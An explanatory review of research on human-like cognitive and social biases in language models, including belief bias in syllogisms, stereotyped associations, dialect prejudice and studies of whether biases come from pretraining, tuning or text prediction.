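Language models make some human-like errors even when a syllogism's content gives no reason to believe or doubt its conclusion. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people on all 64 forms of syllogism. They filled each form with 30 sets of unrelated terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that no conclusion was especially believable. Participants and models chose from eight conclusions and "nothing follows".

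On the 27 forms that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time, and the best model was right about three-quarters of the time. The forms that were hard for the models were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that most people get wrong.

Some errors persisted despite this improvement. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because the premises allow an artist to be a chemist who does not bake. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists and none of them is an artist. Only 3% of human answers were correct, and PaLM 2 also did very badly on this form at every size. The order of the terms in the premises is logically irrelevant, but it influenced both people and models, with a moderately stronger effect on the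 models.

The other 37 forms have no valid conclusion, so the right answer is "nothing follows". People are reluctant to choose that answer, and the models almost never did. A model that rarely answers "nothing follows" would accept many invalid arguments, whether or not it believed their conclusions. To detect belief bias, researchers therefore have to compare invalid arguments that have believable conclusions with invalid arguments that have unbelievable ones, as Evans and colleagues did.

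### Does the effect persist in newer models?

All of the models above date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better on some of these problems. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) tested models on Japanese syllogisms that are valid but have unbelievable conclusions. GPT-5-mini scored up to about 99.7% and Qwen3-32B about 99%, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length first, scored about 80%. The high scores show that these models rarely reject a valid argument because they disbelieve its conclusion. But a model that called every argument valid would also get full marks, so the test can't detect people's most common error in the 1983 study, which was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

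The effect had not disappeared by the end of 2025. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored each syllogism separately for validity and believability, and most of the models it tested did better when the two agreed.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step does not reliably reduce belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this instruction, also telling the model to "ignore the meaning, realism, or plausibility of the statements". The model often still used its written reasoning to defend the answer that belief favoured. In one failure, it treated the fact that birds are not cows as if it settled whether an argument was valid. Evans and colleagues had seen something similar when they asked students to explain their decisions. They interpreted some of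 the explanations as rationalisations of a judgement based on belief. Belief bias was smallest, though still present, among students who seemed to reason from the premises to the conclusion.

Lampinen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning could reduce content effects in large models, particularly when the prompt included examples of exactly the kind of reasoning required. The mixed results suggest that the benefit depends on whether the model uses the extra text to check if the conclusion could be false while the premises are true. If it starts instead from how plausible the conclusion is, it may only defend the same mistake at greater length.

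On harder tasks, content still matters to models trained to reason. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 80 Wason problems about obligations or prohibitions and 80 about arbitrary pairings. One obligation was that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. To get a problem right, a model had to choose both correct cards and no others.

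| Model | Reasons at length? | Correct on obligations and prohibitions | Correct on arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 98.8% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 17.5% | 12.5% |

The two strongest models in this table have the largest gaps, but a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning. Gemma 3 4B has a small gap because it fails at both kinds of rule. As models improve, they can master familiar problems first, which widens the gap until they catch up on unfamiliar ones. A gap of 30 or 40 points still means that something other than logical form affects the answer. This effect is not quite belief bias, since an arbitrary rule about cards is unfamiliar rather than unbelievable.

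Abe and colleagues also tested whether the models choose cards that confirm the rule or cards that match its words. Adding "not" to a rule separates the two. Under the rule "if the number is prime, then the letter is not lowercase", a lowercase letter matches the words, but it must also be checked because it could break the rule. On obligations and prohibitions, the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the correct card for the second half of the rule in 95% of problems of this kind, but in only 55% when neither half contained "not" and the matching card was wrong. This resembles human matching bias. But on arbitrary rules, when the reasoning models picked unnecessary cards, those cards tended not to match the words of the rule.

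These results suggest that belief in the conclusion now has little effect on how reasoning models judge short, valid syllogisms, but content still affects how they apply arbitrary rules. The Wason study tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 and did not include the strongest commercial models of 2026.

Researchers have also begun to reward models for ignoring content as well as for being right. SemEval-2026, a competition in language technology, included a task with 960 syllogisms divided equally between the four cells of the validity and believability table. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the organisers calculated each system's score as

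accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

A system with an accuracy of 95 and no content effect scores 95. At the same accuracy, a content effect of 5 lowers the score to about 34, so a fairly accurate system can score badly if belief still influences its answers.

One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), used a language model to translate each argument into logical formulas and a conventional theorem prover to judge whether the argument was valid. The prover uses only the argument's form, so belief can affect the result only through a faulty translation. The paper also describes a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues traced the parts of a model that carry out syllogistic reasoning. They found mechanisms that work independently of content but are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world. This would explain how a model can be sensitive to logical form and still make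 errors that depend on the argument's subject.

### Is it reasonable to rely on belief?

In daily life, people rarely know that the premises of an argument are true, so the plausibility of the conclusion is useful evidence about them. If a valid argument has the conclusion that cows are flowers, at least one premise must be false, and a sensible person would reject a premise rather than accept the conclusion.

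In a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Someone who is 90% sure of each of two premises should therefore be at least 80% sure of the conclusion. Conversely, someone who gives the conclusion only a 5% chance should have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 95%. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, note that probabilistic theories of reasoning don't need the usual contrast between logic and belief, because in these theories logic governs degrees of belief.

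The main reply is that the task was to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premises, not whether it was true or the argument persuasive. Evans and colleagues told their students to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Lampinen and colleagues likewise told people and models to assume that the first two sentences were true. Under these instructions, the probability of the premises does not affect the correct answer.

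Doubt about the premises also explains only one of the two errors. It can lead someone to reject a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, as about half of the students did in 1983. It doesn't explain why 92% of them accepted an invalid argument when the conclusion was believable. They may have answered the easier question of whether the conclusion was true, but they still misjudged validity.

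Lampinen and colleagues suggest that relying on content may help people draw correct inferences in everyday situations, which are mostly familiar and believable, and may help models predict text, which is mostly believable too. But this habit fails when the belief is wrong. Trippas and colleagues point out that people's beliefs are often misguided and that they need logical reasoning to find out when. Someone who accepts an argument only if they already believe its conclusion cannot use arguments to correct a false belief.

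## Do models carry the social prejudices found in their training text?

Language models learn from text that contains many beliefs about groups of people. Some are true, such as the belief that most nurses in the United States are women, which is a fact about an unequal labour market. Others have no factual basis, such as the idea that people with certain names are unpleasant. Even a true average can lead to an unfair judgement if someone uses it to choose between two equally qualified applicants. Most tests of prejudice assume that a person's group should not affect a judgement to which it is irrelevant, but they vary in how well they separate a prejudice from an accurate report.

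### Associations between words

Some of the earliest strong evidence comes from word embeddings, which are simpler than language models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, that depends on which other words tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts, such as "tulip" and "rose", have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

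In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) compared ready-made embeddings, built from 840 billion tokens of web text, with results from the Implicit Association Test. In this test, people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. They usually respond faster when two ideas they associate, such as flowers and pleasant things, share a key.

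The embedding test uses cosines in place of reaction times. To find out whether male names are closer to career words and female names to family words, it first gives each name w a score:

s(w) = average cosine between w and the career words − average cosine between w and the family words.

The effect size is then

(average s of the male names − average s of the female names) / standard deviation of s across all the names.

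Suppose the male names have an average cosine of 0.30 with career words and 0.20 with family words, so their average score is 0.10. If the female names average 0.22 and 0.28, their score is −0.06. The difference between the two scores is 0.16, so with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 1.6. The effect size for the real embeddings was 1.81, close to the maximum of 2 for two groups of equal size.

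| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
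| Mathematics with male words, arts with female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, arts with female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness with temporary, physical illness with permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's names with unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The embeddings reproduced the direction of all eight human associations, but not their relative strength. The link between gender and career was the weakest of the eight in people and the strongest in the embeddings. Across all eight, the correlation between the human and embedding effect sizes is slightly negative (about −0.1). Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes directly, because the "subjects" of their test are words, not people.

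They also tested the names from a hiring experiment in which researchers answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In the embeddings, those names were also closer to pleasant words.

Other associations were largely accurate. Across 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between an occupation's closeness to female words and the percentage of its US workers who were women in 2015. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with census data was 0.84. No comparable statistic could show that a name is unpleasant. But an embedding stores both kinds of association in the same form, so a program that relies on it cannot distinguish the facts from the prejudices.

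### "We" and "they"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models favour "us" over "them". People do this even when the groups are arbitrary, such as admirers of two different painters. The researchers had each model complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are", collected 2,000 of them, and used another program to classify each as positive, neutral or negative. They counted more positive sentences about "we" than "they" as ingroup solidarity, and more negative sentences about "they" than "we" as outgroup hostility.

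Of the 56 models that could complete the bare phrases, 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". A rise in odds is larger than the corresponding rise in probability. For example, if 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean about 45% of the "We are" sentences were positive.

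The figures were 68% and 70% in human-written sentences from four collections of web text that developers commonly use for pretraining. The models' combined figures were higher, but most individual models did not differ significantly from the human average.

The sentences need not refer to any particular group, so no fact about a group could justify the overall difference. Some of the difference may come from self-promotion in the training text, though, rather than from rivalry between groups. Companies and clubs often introduce themselves on their websites with "We are", and one GPT-2 model completed the phrase with "a group of talented young people".

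Hu and colleagues then changed the training data, and the results are some of the most direct evidence that data can cause such a bias. Pretraining new models on unbiased text would have been too expensive, so they took existing models from three families and trained them further on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. This raised the extra odds of a positive "We are" sentence from 86% to 361%, and those of a negative "They are" sentence from 83% to 550%. The smallest GPT-2 completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican posts, and with "just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic posts.

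The researchers repeated the training with the smallest GPT-2 after removing some sentences from the posts. Removing half of the positive sentences about "we", or half of the negative ones about "they", made little difference. Removing all the sentences of both kinds returned the two biases to roughly their levels before the Twitter training, or lower, and almost eliminated ingroup solidarity.

Since the starting model was the same each time, the differences in bias must come from the posts. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and this version is tiny by current standards. The removed sentences were also very similar to the ones the test counts. The experiment therefore shows that a model reproduces the mix of sentiments in its training text, but not that it acquires a general hostility that would affect other tasks.

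Later training seemed to reduce the bias. Instruction-tuned models showed less outgroup hostility than their base models, and models trained on preference labels scored lower on both measures. However, the preference-trained models received a longer prompt that included a random sentence from the web, which may explain part of the difference.

In records of real conversations, chatbots still showed both biases, and their users showed more outgroup hostility than the chatbots did. So the human baseline depends on whose text researchers choose. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* found that models gave much more varied descriptions of 240 social groups than search completions based on people's queries did.

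*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) reports similar differences between "we" and "they" in Chinese. Instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment, but the gap in toxic language was more persistent. Written Chinese has a separate word for "they" when the group is female, and in several models this word led to more toxic text than the default "they".

### What survives when a model retells a story

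A model can also pass on a stereotype through what it keeps and leaves out when it summarises a text. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested this with a version of the telephone game. ChatGPT summarised a story, summarised its own summary, and then summarised the result. The stories came from five earlier experiments with people.

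One story includes a detail that fits a gender stereotype (a wife cooks for a dinner party to which her husband has invited his boss) and one that does not (she goes out for drinks with friends beforehand). On average, details that fitted the stereotype survived about 6 percentage points more often than those that did not. Other preferences were stronger, with gaps of about 12 points for negative over positive events, 32 for social over nonsocial information, and 52 for threats over other statements about a product. ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. One ambiguous detail was a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or robbery.

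Some of these preferences are sensible. Someone buying running shoes has more reason to care about the risk of sprained ankles than about fabric that may smell. Acerbi and Stubbersfield therefore use "bias" for any tendency to pass on one kind of content more than another, whether or not it is an error. The preference for stereotyped details comes closer to prejudice, although the model may also have kept the cooking because it matters more to a story about a dinner party.

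The human participants had also favoured stereotyped details over the whole chain, but in the early retellings they kept more of the details that contradicted the stereotype. ChatGPT favoured the stereotyped ones from the first summary. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model's preferences come from its training text, which contains a lot of such content because people have long preferred to repeat it. They did not alter the training to test this, and they used only one prompt and one version of ChatGPT, from January 2023.

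### Judging a speaker by dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested how models judge people when the prompt does not mention their race. They gave models short texts in African American English or standardised American English and asked about the writer. In some pairs, both texts had the same meaning. For example, one began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the other began "I am so happy".

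The tests covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers compared the adjectives that the models associated with the dialect to those that Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys since 1933. For the three older models, the five strongest associations included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five in the surveys of 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models' answers were much more favourable. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Their leading adjectives were all positive for African Americans and all negative for the dialect.

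Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback improved what models state about African Americans but did not remove their negative associations with African American English. This is possibly because raters can easily recognise an insult to a named group, but can detect a slightly lower opinion of one writer only by comparing how the model judges the same message in another dialect.

The researchers also describe the models' stereotypes about the dialect as more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments. This comparison is uneven because those experiments named the group and asked people openly, so respondents could hide views they were ashamed of. Asking people to rate the same texts would provide a fairer baseline.

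African American English also affected the models' decisions. They associated its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and least with jobs that require a degree, such as psychologist or economist. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in this dialect.

Tests using texts with the same meaning rule out differences in topic as an explanation. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and noisy text, and concluded that the models were not simply biased against any dialect or any departure from standard English. The link between dialect and occupation could still partly reflect real inequality in who holds which jobs. Such inequality cannot justify the sentencing result, because a defendant's dialect is not evidence of what punishment they deserve.

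### Passing an explicit test

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, the attitudes people report when asked, from implicit bias, the automatic associations measured by indirect tests. The two are only weakly correlated in people. Many researchers now think implicit bias reflects patterns people have absorbed from their surroundings, rather than a hidden personal attitude, as researchers once assumed. This newer interpretation also suits language models, since it does not require them to have attitudes.

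Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 did well on existing tests of social bias. One test includes questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, had not worked hard enough. When there was too little information to decide, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test for language models. The prompt gives two words, such as "boy" and "girl", and a mixed list of school subjects, and the model writes one of the two beside each subject. The score is

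share of sciences paired with "boy" + share of humanities paired with "girl" − 1.

The score is 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype, −1 if every pairing reverses it, and 0 if the pairings are balanced. In one answer, GPT-4 paired "boy" with five of the seven sciences and "girl" with five of the seven humanities, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

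Bai and colleagues tested eight models and found a bias on 19 of 21 topics. But the prompt requires a choice for every word, with no "neither" option. A model with only a slight lean can get the maximum score by following that lean every time, so the score measures how consistent an association is more than how strong it is. The model may also treat the task as a sorting puzzle and use the stereotype as the obvious solution.

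Evidence of bias is harder to dismiss when it comes from a model's decisions rather than its answers to a puzzle. In one test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, then recommended one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It tended to recommend Julia for the wedding workshop. It was also more likely to recommend a White candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one.

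When GPT-4 took the word test and made a decision in the same prompt, a one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Its answers to the word test may have influenced the decision that followed.

GPT-4 showed less bias when it assessed one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, it answered "yes" 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Tests that use only yes-or-no questions can miss a preference, because a model can answer "yes" to both options and still favour one when it has to choose between them.

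Neither the word test nor the decision test checks whether an association is accurate. If more women than men wanted to lead wedding workshops, a guess based on first names would be right more often than chance, yet the test would count it as bias. Treating every consistent departure from an even split as bias makes sense for assigning jobs, but less sense for guessing people's interests. This problem does not arise on the race test, because no statistic could justify pairing "black" with "horrible".

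### Newer models and reversed biases

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on models released in 2024 and 2025. They used 15 topics on which the earlier study had found a consistent bias, and compared the models' answers with and without reasoning beforehand.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
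|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, every model still paired words along stereotyped lines. Reasoning greatly reduced this in Claude. It probably did so in OpenAI's models too, but that comparison was between o3 and GPT-4.1, which may differ in other ways. Reasoning made no significant difference to Gemini or Llama. Llama had no built-in reasoning mode, so the researchers told it to reason step by step.

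The biggest reductions were on familiar stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt or gender with careers. There was almost no change for skin tone or weight, perhaps because words such as "dark" and "thin" have many other uses.

Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations. Some models may therefore balance their answers when they detect a sensitive topic, while the underlying associations remain.

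A model can also be biased in favour of a group that has traditionally faced prejudice. The models that Bai and colleagues tested associated gay people with positive words and favoured gay candidates in decisions. In the dialect study, when the prompt named African Americans, four of the five models described them more favourably than people had in any of the surveys. These descriptions are still generalisations about a whole group.

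Feedback from raters who wanted to avoid offence cannot fully explain such reversals, because two of those four models, RoBERTa and T5, had no training on human feedback. The reasoning models in the 2026 study did not reverse the stereotypes overall, since their average scores across 15 topics stayed above zero, but they could have reversed them on some topics.

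## How can we tell whether these biases come from human data?

Experiments on finished models can show that a bias resembles a human one, even on individual syllogisms, but they seldom show where it came from. To find the source, researchers need to know what makes the bias stronger or weaker.

The model may have copied the bias from text, such as writing by people who preferred a safe option to a better gamble. If so, removing that writing should weaken the bias, just as removing partisan sentences from Twitter posts weakened social identity bias.

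Tuning may instead have created the bias. A base model might not favor safe options until developers train it on example answers written by people who do. If so, two copies of the same base model should end up with different biases if developers tune them on different examples.

A bias that looks human may also come from a weakness in text prediction that leads the model to the same answers people give for other reasons. Such an error should depend on things that matter for prediction, such as how common the wording of the correct answer is. It could appear even if nobody whose writing the model learned from had ever made the mistake.

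More than one of these explanations may be true of the same bias.

### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with tuned versions of the same models. It tested both for belief bias and for two biases in choice, the decoy effect and the certainty effect.

The decoy effect is a change of preference caused by adding an option that nobody has a reason to choose. Suppose a shop sells one phone for $130 with a quality rating of 40, and another for $350 with a rating of 60. It then adds a third phone for $438, also rated 60. The third phone is worse value than the second, so it should not affect the choice between the first two, but it tends to make people switch from the first to the second.

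The certainty effect is the extra appeal of an outcome that is guaranteed. People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but they also prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Either preference is reasonable alone, but together they are inconsistent. If u is the value that a person places on a sum of money, and winning nothing has a value of 0, the first preference means that

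0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the second preference.

The researchers used a simpler bias score than the one in the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Their score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model chose the target option, minus the share of control prompts on which it did. For the decoy and certainty effects, the target is the option that the added element makes more attractive to people. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the control arguments use invented words such as "zint" and "thade". A belief-bias score of 0.65 therefore means that the model was right 65 percentage points more often when common knowledge supported the correct answer than when it could rely only on logic.

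The table gives the score of each base model, followed by the score of its tuned version.

| Bias | GPT-3 to text-davinci-003 | T5 to Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B to Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 to 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
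| Decoy effect, cheaper target | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.20 | −0.05 to −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, more expensive target | −0.15 to −0.02 | 0.02 to −0.18 | 0.03 to 0.24 |

The tuned model scored higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons, although two of the increases were too small to rule out chance (the certainty effect in T5 and the cheaper target in Mistral). T5 and Mistral provide the clearest evidence, because OpenAI has not published exactly how text-davinci-003 differs from GPT-3. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback as well as example answers. An intermediate version, which the researchers treat as only instruction-tuned, scored 0.24 for the certainty effect.

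The exception is Flan-T5 when the target was the more expensive product. It chose that product nearly every time even without a decoy, so a decoy could not make it more popular. When the researchers added a still more expensive decoy, Flan-T5 sometimes chose the decoy instead. People are not known to make this mistake, and the researchers say it contradicts basic human logic.

Tuning may have exposed an existing tendency by teaching the models to engage with the task, although the table at first suggests that tuning created most of these biases. A model can score near zero because it does not process the question. In the decoy test, GPT-3 chose whichever option came last almost every time, so its answers could not show a human reaction to the prices and ratings. The GPT models' accuracy on the syllogisms also rose along with their belief bias.

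The researchers partly tested this by giving the base models a few examples of the question format with unrelated content, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. With these examples, Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. Mistral therefore had the tendency before tuning, or at least could produce it after a few unrelated examples. The other base models' scores stayed low, so this explanation may not apply to them.

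### Swapping the instruction data

If tuning creates a bias, a different model tuned on the same instruction data should show that bias too. Itzhak and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2025 study, using a method they call cross-tuning.

The experiment used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because their makers had published their instruction data and their biases differed after tuning. OLMo's makers had tuned it on the conversations in Tulu-2, and T5's makers had tuned it on the many language tasks in Flan. On valid arguments, the original tuned OLMo had a belief score of −0.32, while the original tuned T5 scored 0.50.

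The researchers then tuned each base model on each dataset separately, which gave four combinations. Random choices during tuning, such as the order of the examples, can also change a model's behaviour. To measure this effect, they ran each combination three times, each with a different random seed (the number that determines those choices), producing 12 models.

The researchers tested every model for 32 biases, including the 30 in the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Treating each model's 32 scores as coordinates places models with similar scores close together. The researchers can then check whether models that share a base model are closer together than models that share instruction data.

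To answer it, the researchers sorted the models into two groups in each way and compared how well the groups held together. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each model, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other models in its own group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap.

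Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and an average of 0.014 for random groupings. A clustering algorithm that split the models into two groups, without information about how the models were made, also reached 0.104. When it used the scores for individual scenarios, its groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

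Some individual biases also depended more on the base model than on the tuning data. On valid arguments, all six models built on OLMo had negative belief scores and all six built on T5 had positive ones, whichever of the two datasets the researchers used to tune them. The framing effect averaged 0.52 and 0.47 for OLMo with the two datasets, and 0.11 and 0.13 for T5.

Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had made by tuning Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. These models also grouped by base model. The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments.

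### How much does the swap prove?

Cross-tuning is much better evidence about causes than a test of finished models, because the researchers changed either the base model or the instruction data and held the other constant. But the groups overlap heavily. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases, a difference of only about 11%. When the researchers used 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instruction data. Both were better than chance, so the instruction data had a detectable effect, though a smaller one than the base model.

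Random seeds also had large effects on some biases. The three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 had the same base model and the same data, but scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias. The first two strongly favoured change, and the third favoured leaving things as they were. Researchers who compare one tuned model with one base model could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of tuning.

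The method of tuning may have made the instruction data look less important than they are. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a smaller set of additional ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The average bias scores of the resulting models correlated only moderately with those of the fully tuned originals (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). On framing, for example, the T5 models scored much lower than the OLMo models in the experiment, but the fully tuned T5 original scored higher than the OLMo one (0.44 versus 0.35). The models built from Llama2 and Mistral help to answer this objection, because their developers had tuned all of the parameters. However, there were only six of these models, and different groups had made them with different procedures.

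All of these models are also small and old by current standards. Developers of newer models put far more effort into training after pretraining, so the relative influence of pretraining and later stages on a model's biases may have changed.

However, the base models hardly showed the biases that Itzhak and colleagues trace to pretraining. OLMo scored 0.00 for the certainty effect and 0.04 and 0.00 for belief bias, and T5 scored 0.09, −0.03 and 0.03. The researchers propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that becomes visible only after tuning. This is plausible, especially given how Mistral responded to a few examples, but the experiment did not measure a latent bias directly. The base model could instead affect how a model learns from instructions. A stronger and a weaker reasoner might learn different habits from the same examples, even if neither was biased beforehand.

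Even if pretraining sets the biases, the model may not have copied them from human errors. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from, and the swap cannot separate the effects of these differences. Itzhak and colleagues say the mechanism is still unclear and could depend on the mix of texts, how developers filter them, and how they split words into tokens. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain the same model on different bodies of text and then tune each version identically. Itzhak and colleagues rejected this experiment as too expensive. Without it, the results are consistent with both copying and errors that come from prediction itself.

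### Errors that come from predicting text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) recommend studying a language model by considering the problem it was trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They reason that a model should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. The decoding method is the same whether or not the message makes sense. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When reversing a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

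How common a task is also affects how well a model does it. In internet text, ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are more than 100 times as common as those that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it wrongly answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

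*Embers of Autoregression* and a later paper, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), explain such errors with Bayes' rule. When a model weighs two possible answers, the odds between them are

(how much better the first fits the question) × (how much more common the first is as text).

For a perfect decoder, a wrong answer does not fit at all, so how common that answer is makes no difference. But suppose a model decodes imperfectly, and the correct answer seems to fit 20 times better than a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 100 times more common in text, the model favors it by 5 to 1.

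GPT-4 could make this mistake even if no person had ever misread a cipher. The model learned from human writing which sentences are common, and the error came from using that information where it did not apply. Human writing is therefore part of the cause, but the model did not inherit a human error.

Belief bias may have a similar origin. A believable conclusion is usually a more likely sentence than an unbelievable one, so a model that favours likely text would tend to favour that conclusion whether or not it followed from the premises. This explanation applies most directly when the model writes or selects the conclusion, and less directly when it only labels a finished argument valid or invalid, because both labels are common words.

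Training a model to reason reduces this dependence but doesn't necessarily remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an unlikely answer. However, it did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder.

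When people share a habit with a model, it can be hard to tell whether the model copied it from them or whether it is an effect of prediction. GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but answered 30 when there were 29, and McCoy and colleagues point out that "30" is much more common in text. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays out of 100 and found that it strongly preferred multiples of five. People like round numbers too, which is why so many appear in text. A model might have learned from human graders to round its marks, or it might produce round numbers simply because they are common, and the marks would look the same either way.

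Shaikh and colleagues also suggest that anchoring comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern in its prompt and continue it. If a prompt contains several high numbers, the model is likely to continue with another. This would pull estimates towards an anchor even if the training text contained no examples of people being anchored. They did not test this interpretation by changing a model's training.

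A model's mistakes need not come from mistakes in its data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that a well-trained base model should produce certain kinds of false statements even if everything it learned from was true. This is partly because producing a correct answer is harder than recognising one. For example, a model that has learned what birthdays look like can easily give a plausible but wrong date for an obscure person. The argument concerns factual errors, not cognitive biases.

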